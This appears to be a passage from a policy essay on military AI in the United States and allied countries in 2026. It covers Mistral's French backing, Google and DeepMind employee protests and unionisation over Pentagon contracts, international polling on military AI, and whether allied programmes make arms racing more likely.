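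Still, Mensch has a point about the gap between words and orders. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) notes that critics had long seen a gap between the political emphasis on Mistral and its size. Europe's other governments and companies have been slow to follow France. Journal du Net's *L'AI Now Summit de Mistral, un show à l'américaine* reports that most of the customers on stage at Mistral's summit in May 2026 were French, and that they offered more praise than figures. It also reports that AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, called sovereignty his first criterion. Mensch's argument perhaps works best for the defense ministry, and the security designation a month after his testimony gave the ministry a faster way to buy.

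Much of the French sponsorship appears to be rhetoric, judging by the sums involved. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, more than ten times the average yearly amount in the French armed forces' original AI budget. Bpifrance's investments helped at the start, but private and foreign investors have long provided most of the money. The state's share is larger in Canada, where the federal government will have supplied nearly a quarter of Cohere's round if the company raises the full C$7 billion and meets its targets.

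## Employee protest inside and outside the United States

A president who introduces an AI company to customers still can't make its engineers stay. Few people know how to train a large model, and competitors are always trying to hire them, so employees who object to military work have some power over their company.

The mildest form of protest is a private objection to a manager, which works mainly if the manager fears that something worse will follow. An open letter shows how many colleagues agree, and may damage the company's reputation with customers and potential recruits. Employees can also refuse to work on a particular project, though this achieves little if the company can easily give the work to someone else. When an employee resigns, the company permanently loses a skilled person, but the remaining critics also lose an ally. A union can organize a strike, and in many countries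 an employer has to bargain with a formally recognized union.

### Project Maven and what followed

Google employees won the best-known of these disputes in 2018, over the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to The Next Web, and several resigned. Managers defended the contract at first but later decided not to renew it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

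The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* mentions reports that American forces have used Maven for targeting in the Iran war. Google removed its promise from its website in February 2025, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

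Google was much less patient with protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. In 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had taken part, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, or 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking its leaders to deny military users access to its technology. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* quotes one employee as saying they got "no meaningful response from leadership".

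### The letters of 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits set off a new round of protest in February 2026. Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. In a separate letter, more than 100 Google AI employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits on Gemini, according to The Decoder.

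The open letter had just over 200 signers on 27 February, the day OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). By 10 March it had nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). Many of them therefore probably signed too late to influence OpenAI's decision. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, left over the controversy.

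On 27 April, while Google was still negotiating over classified work, hundreds of its employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, urging him to refuse all such work (Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026)). This demand went further than February's because it would have ruled out translating a secret document as well as choosing a target. The Next Web reported more than 580 signers, including over 20 directors or vice presidents, and AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600.

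Within about a day of the letter, Google amended its contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The talks must have been nearly finished when the letter arrived. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind who resigned in June, later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. If he is right, these private assurances may have kept some employees from protesting while protest could still have helped.

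Google has said its agreements include conditions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that employees who left consider these conditions weaker than the company claims. On an air-gapped network, Google would also struggle to tell whether anyone had broken the conditions.

The Pentagon did lose Google's help with one weapons project that year. On 11 February the company withdrew from a $100 million competition to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. It told the government that it lacked resources, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records that refer to an ethics review before the decision. The withdrawal came two weeks before the first of the 2026 letters, so they can't have caused it. The Maven protest may have contributed, because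 Google began reviewing AI projects against its ethical principles after that dispute.

| Protest | Signers | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven petition, 2018 | About 4,000 | End work on drone footage | Google did not renew the contract |
| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | About 200 | Deny military users access | No change to a contract |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Nearly 900 | Refuse domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | Did not stop OpenAI or Google from signing |
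| Letter to Jeff Dean, February 2026 | More than 100 | Put the same limits on Gemini | Google accepted "any lawful" use |
| Letter to Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | More than 600 | Refuse all classified work | Google signed within about a day |

Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in 2018 and has roughly 190,000 now. The share who signed fell from nearly 5% for the Maven letter to about 0.3% for the letter to Pichai. But 5% of DeepMind's employees signed a letter in 2024 and won no concessions, so the share of signers can't fully explain why some protests succeed and others fail.

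Giving in to employees had also become riskier for companies. In 2018 Google could drop one contract and keep its other government business. By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic had faced consequences for refusing. Nolan judged that the employees' leverage now looked limited, and the outcome supports that judgment.

### DeepMind's London staff

Google DeepMind complicates the claim that employees in allied countries protest less. Its London staff work for an American owner, and they have organized more formally than most of their American colleagues. They also have an older grievance, because when Google bought the lab in 2014, it promised that the lab's technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes.

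Sofia Liguori, an Italian engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She learned about Nimbus when Google fired the American protesters, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. In February 2026, she helped organize a demonstration outside the London office. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced its classified deal in April. She resigned in October and said afterwards that the staff should have gone on strike.

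Liguori's resignation didn't affect the Pentagon deal, but it may improve her former colleagues' terms of employment. She published DeepMind's contract for researchers, which forbids them from sharing negative opinions about the company for the rest of their lives. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the company now wants to amend that clause.

The union campaign became public in May 2026. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, but employees outside the union did not take part. Google replied that there had been no vote to unionise. The campaigners want Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI, restore its old promise on weapons, create an independent ethics body and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds.

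DeepMind declined to recognize the unions voluntarily, in its words, "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). It did agree to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). By 1 December a formal vote of about 1,200 London staff was approaching. A majority for the union wouldn't necessarily mean that most staff oppose military work, because people also join unions over pay and job security. An earlier recognition drive at Google's British company focused on layoffs and disciplinary procedures (Unite, *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*).

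Even if the unions win the vote, they may have no say over the Pentagon contract. DeepMind argues that staff can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. Semafor also reports in *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) that British law limits unions' influence to issues like working conditions.

The demand by DeepMind's employees for a right to refuse projects may help bring a strike under the legal protection for trade disputes. In 1977, BBC staff threatened to stop a football match from being broadcast to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal decided that this was not a trade dispute, so the law on strikes did not protect it. But Lord Denning suggested that it might have been one if the staff had first asked for a contract term excusing them from such work. Later judges have been more skeptical, but the case still suggests that DeepMind's employees would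 have stronger legal protection if they struck for a right of refusal than if they struck against the Pentagon deal itself.

Some employees have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop doing work that improves Gemini, and this could hurt the company. Steinhorn, whose account is sympathetic to the union, writes that DeepMind worries so much about losing researchers that it has had no layoffs in years. However, Google has researchers elsewhere who could take over some of the work, and Semafor suggests that a union might encourage the company to slow its British investment. Protest is also risky for individuals. A former DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin claims that the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for Israel, but Google disputes his claim (tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*).

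The London campaign shows that engineers in an allied country will organize against military work. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would oppose their own country's forces, because their demands name the American and Israeli militaries but not the British one. A current DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States seemed more worried about AI threatening humanity's existence than about military contracts. That is one person's impression, but it reverses the usual contrast.

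### Why other allied developers might see less protest

Public letters are a poor measure of dissent at companies like Mistral, Cohere and Naver, partly because of the companies' size. Mistral has about 1,000 employees. If they objected at the same rate as the Google employees who wrote to Pichai, three would sign, and they would probably talk to the founders instead of writing to the newspapers. At the rate of Google's Project Maven protest, about 50 would sign, enough for a letter but few enough for the founders to meet in one room. A small company that never faced a public petition might still have had several private arguments.

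Size can't fully explain the difference, because DeepMind's London office is about as big as Mistral. But DeepMind's staff have help that Mistral's would lack, including thousands of Google colleagues with experience of earlier protests and journalists who already follow the company's military work.

A more convincing explanation is that some companies had never promised to limit military work. DeepMind's staff could point to promises Google made in 2014 and 2018, and OpenAI's usage policy banned military uses until January 2024. Mistral's chief executive openly leaves such limits to the French ministry, so an engineer there who disagreed with him couldn't accuse him of going back on his word. A broken promise also makes it easier for employees to organize, since people who disagree about pacifism can agree that the company should do what it said.

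Helsing's employees have presumably accepted military work in principle, because the company has made defense software since its founding in 2021 and people who object can apply elsewhere. This self-selection explains much less at Naver, LG or Mistral, where most products are civilian. It may become more important at Mistral as new employees join knowing about the army agreement.

Russia's nearness should matter most at companies whose products go to Ukraine. A Helsing engineer can reasonably believe the company's drones help a country defend itself against invasion. But Europeans don't therefore accept every military customer. Britain arms Ukraine too, and DeepMind staff in London still object to their employer's role in Gaza and Iran. The signers of the 2024 letter said their objection wasn't about any particular conflict, while the union campaign names two militaries. The staff's reaction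 to a Google contract to supply Ukraine would show how much their objections depend on the war.

Labor law seems to favor protest in Europe more than in the United States. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, while employees in Europe usually have more protection. Yet American employees have protested repeatedly. In 1989 Germany's Federal Labor Court considered the case of a doctor who had refused to help develop an anti-nausea drug because armies might have given it to soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear war. The court held that employers must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when they assign work, although they may dismiss the employee if they have no other work to offer. DeepMind's staff are campaigning for similar protection.

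European law may make dissent quieter, though, because French and German employees can elect works councils, which raise problems with management inside the company. British unions have also had rights of access to workplaces since 30 October 2026, and Google has already made an access agreement with another union, Prospect (ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement covers about 7,000 employees in Britain but not DeepMind, for which Google is expected to make a separate arrangement, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Naver has had a union since 2018, so its engineers have an organization that could object.

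The United Arab Emirates forbids unions and strikes. Many engineers there are foreigners whose right to stay depends on their job, and public criticism of the government can lead to prison. A lack of protest at G42 or the Technology Innovation Institute would therefore not show what their employees think.

The claim that employees in allied countries protest less is therefore unproven, and DeepMind is a strong exception if one counts it as British. The claim that they win less has even weaker support. American employees won a clear victory over a military contract eight years ago, but their 2026 letters didn't stop OpenAI or Google from signing.

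### Objection from outside the companies

Some of the strongest opposition to military AI in allied countries has come from outside the companies that develop it. Around 70 German universities have adopted "civil clauses", which commit their research to peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen passed the first in 1986. A strict clause can deprive a defense company of research partners, but universities differ in how they interpret theirs. Bavaria, where Helsing has its headquarters, banned such clauses in 2024.

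Japan's main scientific academy, the Science Council of Japan, renewed its opposition to military research in 2017, two years after the defense ministry began offering grants to universities. University applications stayed well below their first-year level for several years but have since recovered.

A sharper confrontation took place in South Korea in 2018, when more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading technical university, after it opened a military AI center with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Within days the university's president promised that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott. KAIST kept the center and said it had never planned such weapons, so the promise required little change. But KAIST made it quickly because a university needs foreign colleagues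 for conferences, joint papers and visiting posts.

The musicians who objected to Helsing in 2025 had less influence over the company. Spotify's founder, Daniel Ek, had become Helsing's chairman, and his investment firm led a large funding round that June. Deerhoof, King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard and Massive Attack were among the bands that decided to remove their music from Spotify. Helsing replied that its technology was for European deterrence and Ukraine's defense, and that reports of its use in other wars were false. Spotify could lose some listeners because of the boycott, but Helsing sells to governments, and the German military ordered its attack drones the following year.

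## Public opinion on military AI

Most people can influence military AI only through the governments that buy it, although Spotify subscribers can cancel over its founder's investment in Helsing. Polls from 2025 and 2026 mostly contradict the fifth claim about the allies, which is that their citizens differ more from Americans than from one another in how far they accept military AI. Americans' acceptance is usually near the middle of the range, and they differ from allied publics mainly in how much they trust the United States.

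### Attitudes that polls merge

Polls on AI and war measure several different attitudes, though news reports often treat them all as measures of support for "military AI". A person may worry about AI in general but still want the army to have it because other armies do, or may want a bigger defense budget but no AI weapons. AI that sorts satellite pictures or schedules deliveries is much less controversial than a weapon that selects targets without a human. Even a person who accepts such a weapon may not trust the government that would use it or, in an allied country, the American company that would supply the software.

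General worry about AI is a particularly bad guide to opinion on military AI. Americans worry about AI more than nearly all their allies do, but their opposition to military AI doesn't stand out in the same way. In a 37-country Gallup poll, Americans were the most concerned about AI, and only 36% of them considered it mostly helpful rather than harmful (Cave, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*). In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), about half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

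Public opinion in the United States and allied countries hardly differs on some general questions about AI. In September 2026, the British pollster Public First asked people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain whether to pause the development of more powerful AI. Between 45% and 51% in each country favored a pause, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian-language report on the poll. The margin of error was about two points either way, so the six countries are hard to tell apart.

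### Six military uses of AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the best directly comparable evidence. For the paper, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came to a head. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The table gives average ratings for the United States and the six treaty allies surveyed, with shortened descriptions of the uses.

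| Use of AI | US | UK | Germany | France | Finland | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.04 | 5.19 | 5.30 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.08 | 5.02 | 5.10 | 5.20 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.98 | 5.14 | 5.21 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 5.04 | 5.22 |
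| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.93 | 5.12 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.22 | 4.65 | 4.87 |
| **Overall** | 4.88 | 4.61 | 4.83 | 4.97 | 4.79 | 5.00 | 5.15 |

The American overall rating is halfway between the British and Spanish ratings, so Britain and Spain differ from each other twice as much as either differs from the United States. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true. People in every country liked the fully autonomous system least, but only the British average fell below 4, the middle of the scale.

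With samples of this size, the difference between Americans and Britons over the autonomous system is too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily account for the smaller differences between Americans and respondents in Germany and France. About a third of the French sample gave no rating for the system, compared with 22% of Americans, and those who did answer may care more about defense than those who didn't.

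Translation is another problem, because a question can mean something slightly different in Finnish than in English. The study's tests supported comparing national averages only if the three lethal uses and the three non-lethal uses are treated as separate groups. The United States ranks fourth of these seven countries in both groups.

Nationality explained only about 5% of the variation in support across the nine countries. The rest was among people within each country. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) found much the same for civilian uses. Across 29 countries, nationality explained only 5–7% of the variation in views on job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery.

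A person's general view of AI is a much better predictor. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's perceived benefits went with 0.45 points more support for its military use. Willingness to use military force came second, at 0.17 points. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, which surprised the researchers. These people may want their own army to have something so dangerous before a rival does, or they may just take AI more seriously, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which.

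Attitudes to force don't explain how the countries ranked, though. British respondents were slightly more hawkish than Americans but gave the lowest ratings. Italians were the least hawkish of the allies but rated all three lethal uses higher than Americans did.

The survey left out Japan, South Korea, Canada, Ukraine and the UAE. Bautista and colleagues found the Japanese and South Koreans consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery, which might suggest that they would also accept military AI fairly readily. This inference is especially weak for Japan, where the constitution renounces war and many people care that it does.

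### How the wording changes the answer

In the same survey, Americans strongly agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control, with an average rating of 6.05 out of 7. Yet they found a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention slightly more appropriate than not, with an average of 4.31. The averages for Germany, France and Spain show the same inconsistency. The question about the autonomous system described it as a "defense system" on a battlefield, which probably sounds more acceptable than a machine deciding who lives. A question about an autonomous weapon used to attack would presumably have received lower ratings.

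Public support for AI weapons also depends on whether the question mentions a rival. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it. Opinion shifted when the question supposed that another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Both questions are fair, though the second is closer to the choice that governments believe they face. Supporters and opponents of these weapons could therefore both quote the poll accurately.

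Different wording can even reverse the order of countries. In February 2026 Public First asked people in five countries whether their government should allow AI systems to make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, even if that made the decisions less transparent. Germans were the most willing, at 33%, compared with 26% in the United States, Britain, France and Canada, according to the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*'s account of the *Politico* poll. In the Ipsos survey, which began less than two weeks earlier, Germans rated the autonomous system lower than Americans and the French did. Neither result is a sound basis for a general theory of German attitudes.

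The German figure looks even odder next to an older Ipsos poll. In late 2020, Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and 68% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 55% of Americans. Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have changed German opinion since then, but the questions in the two polls differ too much to confirm this.

### Defense budgets and trust in Washington

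Support for defense spending depends heavily on whether the pollster mentions the cost. In the February poll, most people in Britain, Canada, France and Germany wanted their country to spend more. When the question specified trade-offs such as higher taxes, borrowing or cuts elsewhere, French support was only 28%, down from 40% a year earlier (Politis, *Western Publics Fear Global War Within Five Years*, 2026). But in a seven-country YouGov survey, 53% of French respondents said they would accept cuts to public services to pay for defense. The two figures can't both be reliable guides to what French voters would accept.

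Germans can also want a strong army without wanting to use it. Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse* (2025) found that 72% of Germans backed plans to almost double defense spending within a decade. A year later, Defence24's *A shift in Germany. Most oppose military aid to Ukraine* (2026) reported that most Germans opposed military aid to Ukraine and 64% did not want their country to take military leadership in Europe. Neither finding shows whether Germans want the extra money spent on military AI.

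Americans trust the United States to behave responsibly in the world much more than its European allies do. On a seven-point scale, Jungherr and colleagues found that Americans averaged 4.64 and the six European allies between 2.61 and 3.07, so the Europeans were far closer to one another than to Americans. Spaniards and Italians trusted China slightly more than the United States. Taiwan's average, 4.02, was closer to the American average than to any of the European ones.

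Other polls found similar results in Europe and Canada. European Pravda's *Poll* (2026) reports that 57% of Canadians and half of Germans called the United States an unreliable ally. The British were more evenly divided, with 39% calling it unreliable and 35% reliable. CBS News' *Just 1 in 10 Europeans now view the U.S. as an ally* (2026) describes a survey of more than 19,000 Europeans, most of whom wanted their governments to buy more weapons from European countries.

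No published poll appears to have asked allied publics whether they would trust OpenAI or Google to supply their armed forces. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) probably has the nearest question. It reports that a median of 37% across 25 countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the EU. That may be good news for the French developer Mistral, but the question was about the American government rather than American companies, and many Europeans who distrust that government still use ChatGPT every day.

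In Politico and Cluster17's *The European Pulse* (2026), 87% of people in six EU countries wanted Europe to become more self-reliant even "at a higher economic cost". That majority might shrink if the question specified the cost, as support for defense spending did. Asking people whether they would accept a weaker French model in place of a better American one would be a fairer test, particularly if the question mentioned soldiers who have to rely on the model.

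### What Americans thought of the Anthropic dispute

Americans mostly agreed with Anthropic about its two remaining limits. On 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum, the pollster Morning Consult asked Americans about the dispute. Penalizing Anthropic was government overreach to 47% and a national security necessity to 29%, according to *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. Republicans who had heard of the dispute were more evenly split, with 44% considering the penalty necessary and 39% considering it overreach.

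A second poll, commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), followed in March, just after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The group's vice president for policy had called for Congress to investigate the designation. About 26% of respondents had at least a fair amount of trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them, and 61% had little or none. This kind of distrust helps explain why many Americans would let a company set limits for an elected government, even though they could in principle vote that government out.

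The table sets these results beside the multi-country polls. The single-country results are not comparable with one another or with anything above them.

| Pollster | Dates and sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same question in the US and allied countries** | | | |
| Ipsos, for Jungherr and colleagues | 28 January–2 March 2026; 1,000 in each of nine countries | How far do you trust the United States to behave responsibly? (1–7) | US 4.64; Spain 3.07; Italy 3.01; UK 2.92; Finland 2.92; France 2.76; Germany 2.61 |
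| Public First, for Politico | 6–9 February 2026; about 10,300 in five countries | Should government allow AI to make life-and-death battlefield decisions, even if less transparent? | Yes: Germany 33%; US, UK, France and Canada 26% |
| Public First, for Politico | 13–15 September 2026; over 2,000 in each of six countries | Should development of more powerful AI pause? | Yes: 45–51% in each country |
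| **One country only, not comparable** | | | |
| Morning Consult, for ITIF | 25 February 2026; 1,976 Americans | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, or must they give the military full access? | May restrict 53%; full access 29% |
| Morning Consult, for Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March 2026; 2,200 Americans | Should a human have to approve lethal force before an AI system can kill? | Yes 73%; no 13% |
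| Forsa, for the Körber Foundation | 15–28 September 2026; 1,501 Germans | Should Germany give Ukraine military aid? | Support 46%; oppose 53% |

No pollster appears to have asked ITIF's question about company limits in France, Britain or any other allied country, so it is unclear whether the French public shares Mensch's view that the defense ministry should set such limits. There also seems to be no directly comparable survey on the military use of language models. The closest substitute is the Ipsos question about AI that suggests attack options in combat, which a language model might do. Americans rated this use about the same as Germans and the French did, and higher than Britons did. But respondents may have been thinking of almost any kind of software.

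Most Americans also know little about how their armed forces already use these models. In a September 2026 poll by YouGov and the Institute for Global Affairs, only 8% had heard "a lot" about military AI in the war with Iran (Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026)). Jonathan Guyer, who co-wrote the survey, thought people would be "pretty shocked" to learn that intelligence officers use the same tools as students doing homework. If he is right, opinions about military language models could change quickly once people hear more about them.

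### Whether opinion changes policy

The Anthropic dispute suggests that majority support does little by itself to protect an AI developer. Hegseth designated the company about a week after the February poll, and the later setbacks for his policy came from a judge. Voters seldom choose a president based on one supplier's contract terms, and most of the people who sided with Anthropic in a survey had not been following the dispute closely.

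Customers may have more influence than voters. After OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, many users deleted ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal, and OpenAI kept the contract but added wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's employees were also protesting, so the change wasn't due to the public alone, but it is the clearest recent case of a developer changing its military terms under outside pressure. A boycott would be harder to organize against Helsing or Cohere, which don't depend on consumers.

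Concern about public opinion seems to have contributed to Germany's delay in arming its drones, which have human pilots. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then part of the governing coalition, refused to let the Bundeswehr arm its leased Heron drones, arguing that the public had not yet debated the question enough. Many Social Democrats also had objections of their own. The next coalition accepted armed drones in principle in 2021, and parliamentary committees approved the weapons in April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

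Public unease about autonomous weapons has at least affected what officials say. Hegseth told a Senate committee in May 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to Mother Jones. He evidently thought it worth reassuring people, even though his department had insisted on "any lawful use". Jungherr and colleagues expect public resistance to be strongest against weapons that kill without human oversight and weaker against other military uses of AI. If they are right, a ministry in America or Europe that buys a model to summarize intelligence reports or propose targets would face little opposition from voters.

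There is less evidence that opinion affects which country's products a ministry buys. The British and German forces ordered their isolated Google clouds in 2025, before the polls that found low trust in Washington, so those orders don't show that ministries ignore the public. The renewals will be a better test, although by then ministries will also have to consider the cost of moving years of work to another supplier, which no pollster has asked voters about.

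## Whether the allied pattern makes arms racing less likely

A Russian general planning for war with France would care much more about what French forces can do with AI than about who sold it to them. If allied programs are smaller and more defensive than the American one, Russia and China may have less reason to respond to them. But several national programs may be harder to restrain than one.

### Arms races and other build-ups

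In an arms race, rivals build up military capability in response to one another, faster than they otherwise would. Two countries can both spend more on drones for years without racing if each is reacting to something else. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) quotes a UN General Assembly resolution from the same year that warned of "an emerging arms race" in autonomous weapons. The resolution listed a lower threshold for conflict as a separate danger, so a race isn't the only way such weapons could make war more likely.

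A country can rearm without its rival responding. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany began to replace equipment and ammunition that it had neglected for decades. Germany's rearmament becomes an arms race if Russia responds by building more than it had planned and Germany then responds to that.

Commercial rivalry drives much of the progress in AI. Mistral would train its next model even if no army wanted one, because it competes with Google and Anthropic for customers such as banks and manufacturers. Smaller military budgets would hardly slow this competition. The resulting models still matter to armies, because a model that helps a bank find security flaws in its own software can also help a military find them in an enemy's.

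The security dilemma is a common cause of arms races. One country's defensive measures alarm another, which can't be sure what they are for and arms itself in turn, although neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is mildest when defense is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with software, because a model that spots incoming missiles may share most of its code with one that picks targets, and satellite photographs can't show the difference.

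### The reassuring argument

The case that the allied pattern makes racing less likely rests on three premises:

1. Allied military AI programs are small.
2. Rivals decide how much to build mainly by looking at the size of the programs they face.
3. A system that a country builds to avoid depending on others serves its own defense.

If all three are true, allied programs add little to any race.

The allied programs are small in total. The Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems was more than ten times as large as any allied plan with a clear annual figure. The gap is probably even larger for general-purpose models, because they need so much computing power. But a modest budget buys many cheap drones, and a rival that expects to fight the allies together will count their combined forces.

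Rivals may not respond mainly to size. In 2017 the United States deployed a single THAAD missile-defense battery in South Korea. THAAD can only shoot down missiles, but China objected that its radar could reach into Chinese territory, and retaliated against South Korean companies and tourism. The dispute shows that a small defensive system can alarm a much larger power, though not that China built more weapons because of it.

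Russia and Ukraine are a clearer case of action and reaction. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia did the same the following year. Both keep changing their jamming and guidance in response to each other. Russia has to respond to the drones that hit its soldiers, however little Ukraine paid for them. But countries at war have little choice but to respond, so this is weaker evidence of how Russia would react to a French language model in peacetime. Military planners looking ten years ahead may focus more on budgets.

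The premise about defense is the weakest, because sovereignty determines who can switch a system off and has little to do with what the system is for. Germany has bought attack drones from German companies, and Britain's planned targeting web would help its forces strike at long range. France has put defense AI on the same level as its nuclear deterrent, which is meant to protect France but consists entirely of weapons that could destroy cities.

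The argument that the allied pattern reassures rivals is fairly strong for coastal defenses and office software, but weak for systems that find or attack distant targets. A short-range drone that can attack a landing ship near Japan but can't reach China is hard to mistake for preparation for an invasion. A chatbot that summarizes notes for French staff officers shouldn't alarm anyone either.

### Mensch's answer to Pope Leo

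Arthur Mensch defends military AI without relying on any of these premises. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV urged international regulation to curb the development of AI and warned against using it in war. When reporters asked Mensch about this, he said his side was all for peace, but because threatening adversaries use AI, "we do need to have our own capabilities" (RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026)).

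An allied military AI program could prevent a war through deterrence, even if it also added to an arms race. If French forces can process intelligence as fast as Russian forces, a Russian attack is less likely to succeed, so Russia is less likely to try one. The risk of racing therefore has to be weighed against the risk of falling behind.

However, deterrence requires capability, and it doesn't matter to an attacker whether that capability is French or American. Europe needs its "own" models only if it might lose access to the American ones, so Mensch's argument depends on distrust of the United States as well as fear of Russia. Mistral also gains from both. RTÉ reports that Mistral announced Airbus as a new customer on the same occasion, including for defense work.

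A Chinese or Russian executive could give the same answer as Mensch, with America or Europe as the adversary. If every government accepts that answer and none decides how much capability is enough, each side's improvements justify further improvements by the other, and reasonable people can produce an arms race that none of them wants.

Mensch also responded as if Leo had asked Europe to disarm alone, when Leo had proposed international regulation, which would apply to Europe's adversaries too. A stronger objection would be that the adversaries might cheat. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would struggle to verify that a drone's software waits for a human to approve a strike, because an update could remove that step in minutes.

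### When an extra competitor raises the danger

Critics of national AI programs argue that each new program adds another government that must agree to any limits. They also argue that a country that is behind may cut corners to catch up, and that rivals can cite the new program as an excuse for their own.

The excuse that allied developers' military work might give other governments matters least, because a government that wants to build AI weapons can already point to the American program. There is also little public sign that Russia or China justifies its own program by pointing to Mistral or Cohere.

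*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known analysis of cutting corners on safety. It models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which the model draws at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster that harms everyone.

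If a team wins safely, it gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A disaster gives every team 0, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The effect of an extra team depends on what the teams know:

- **Nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own.** Every team chooses the same safety level, which is the maximum capability divided by the number of teams times enmity, but never more than 1. An extra team raises the danger if it pushes this level below 1.
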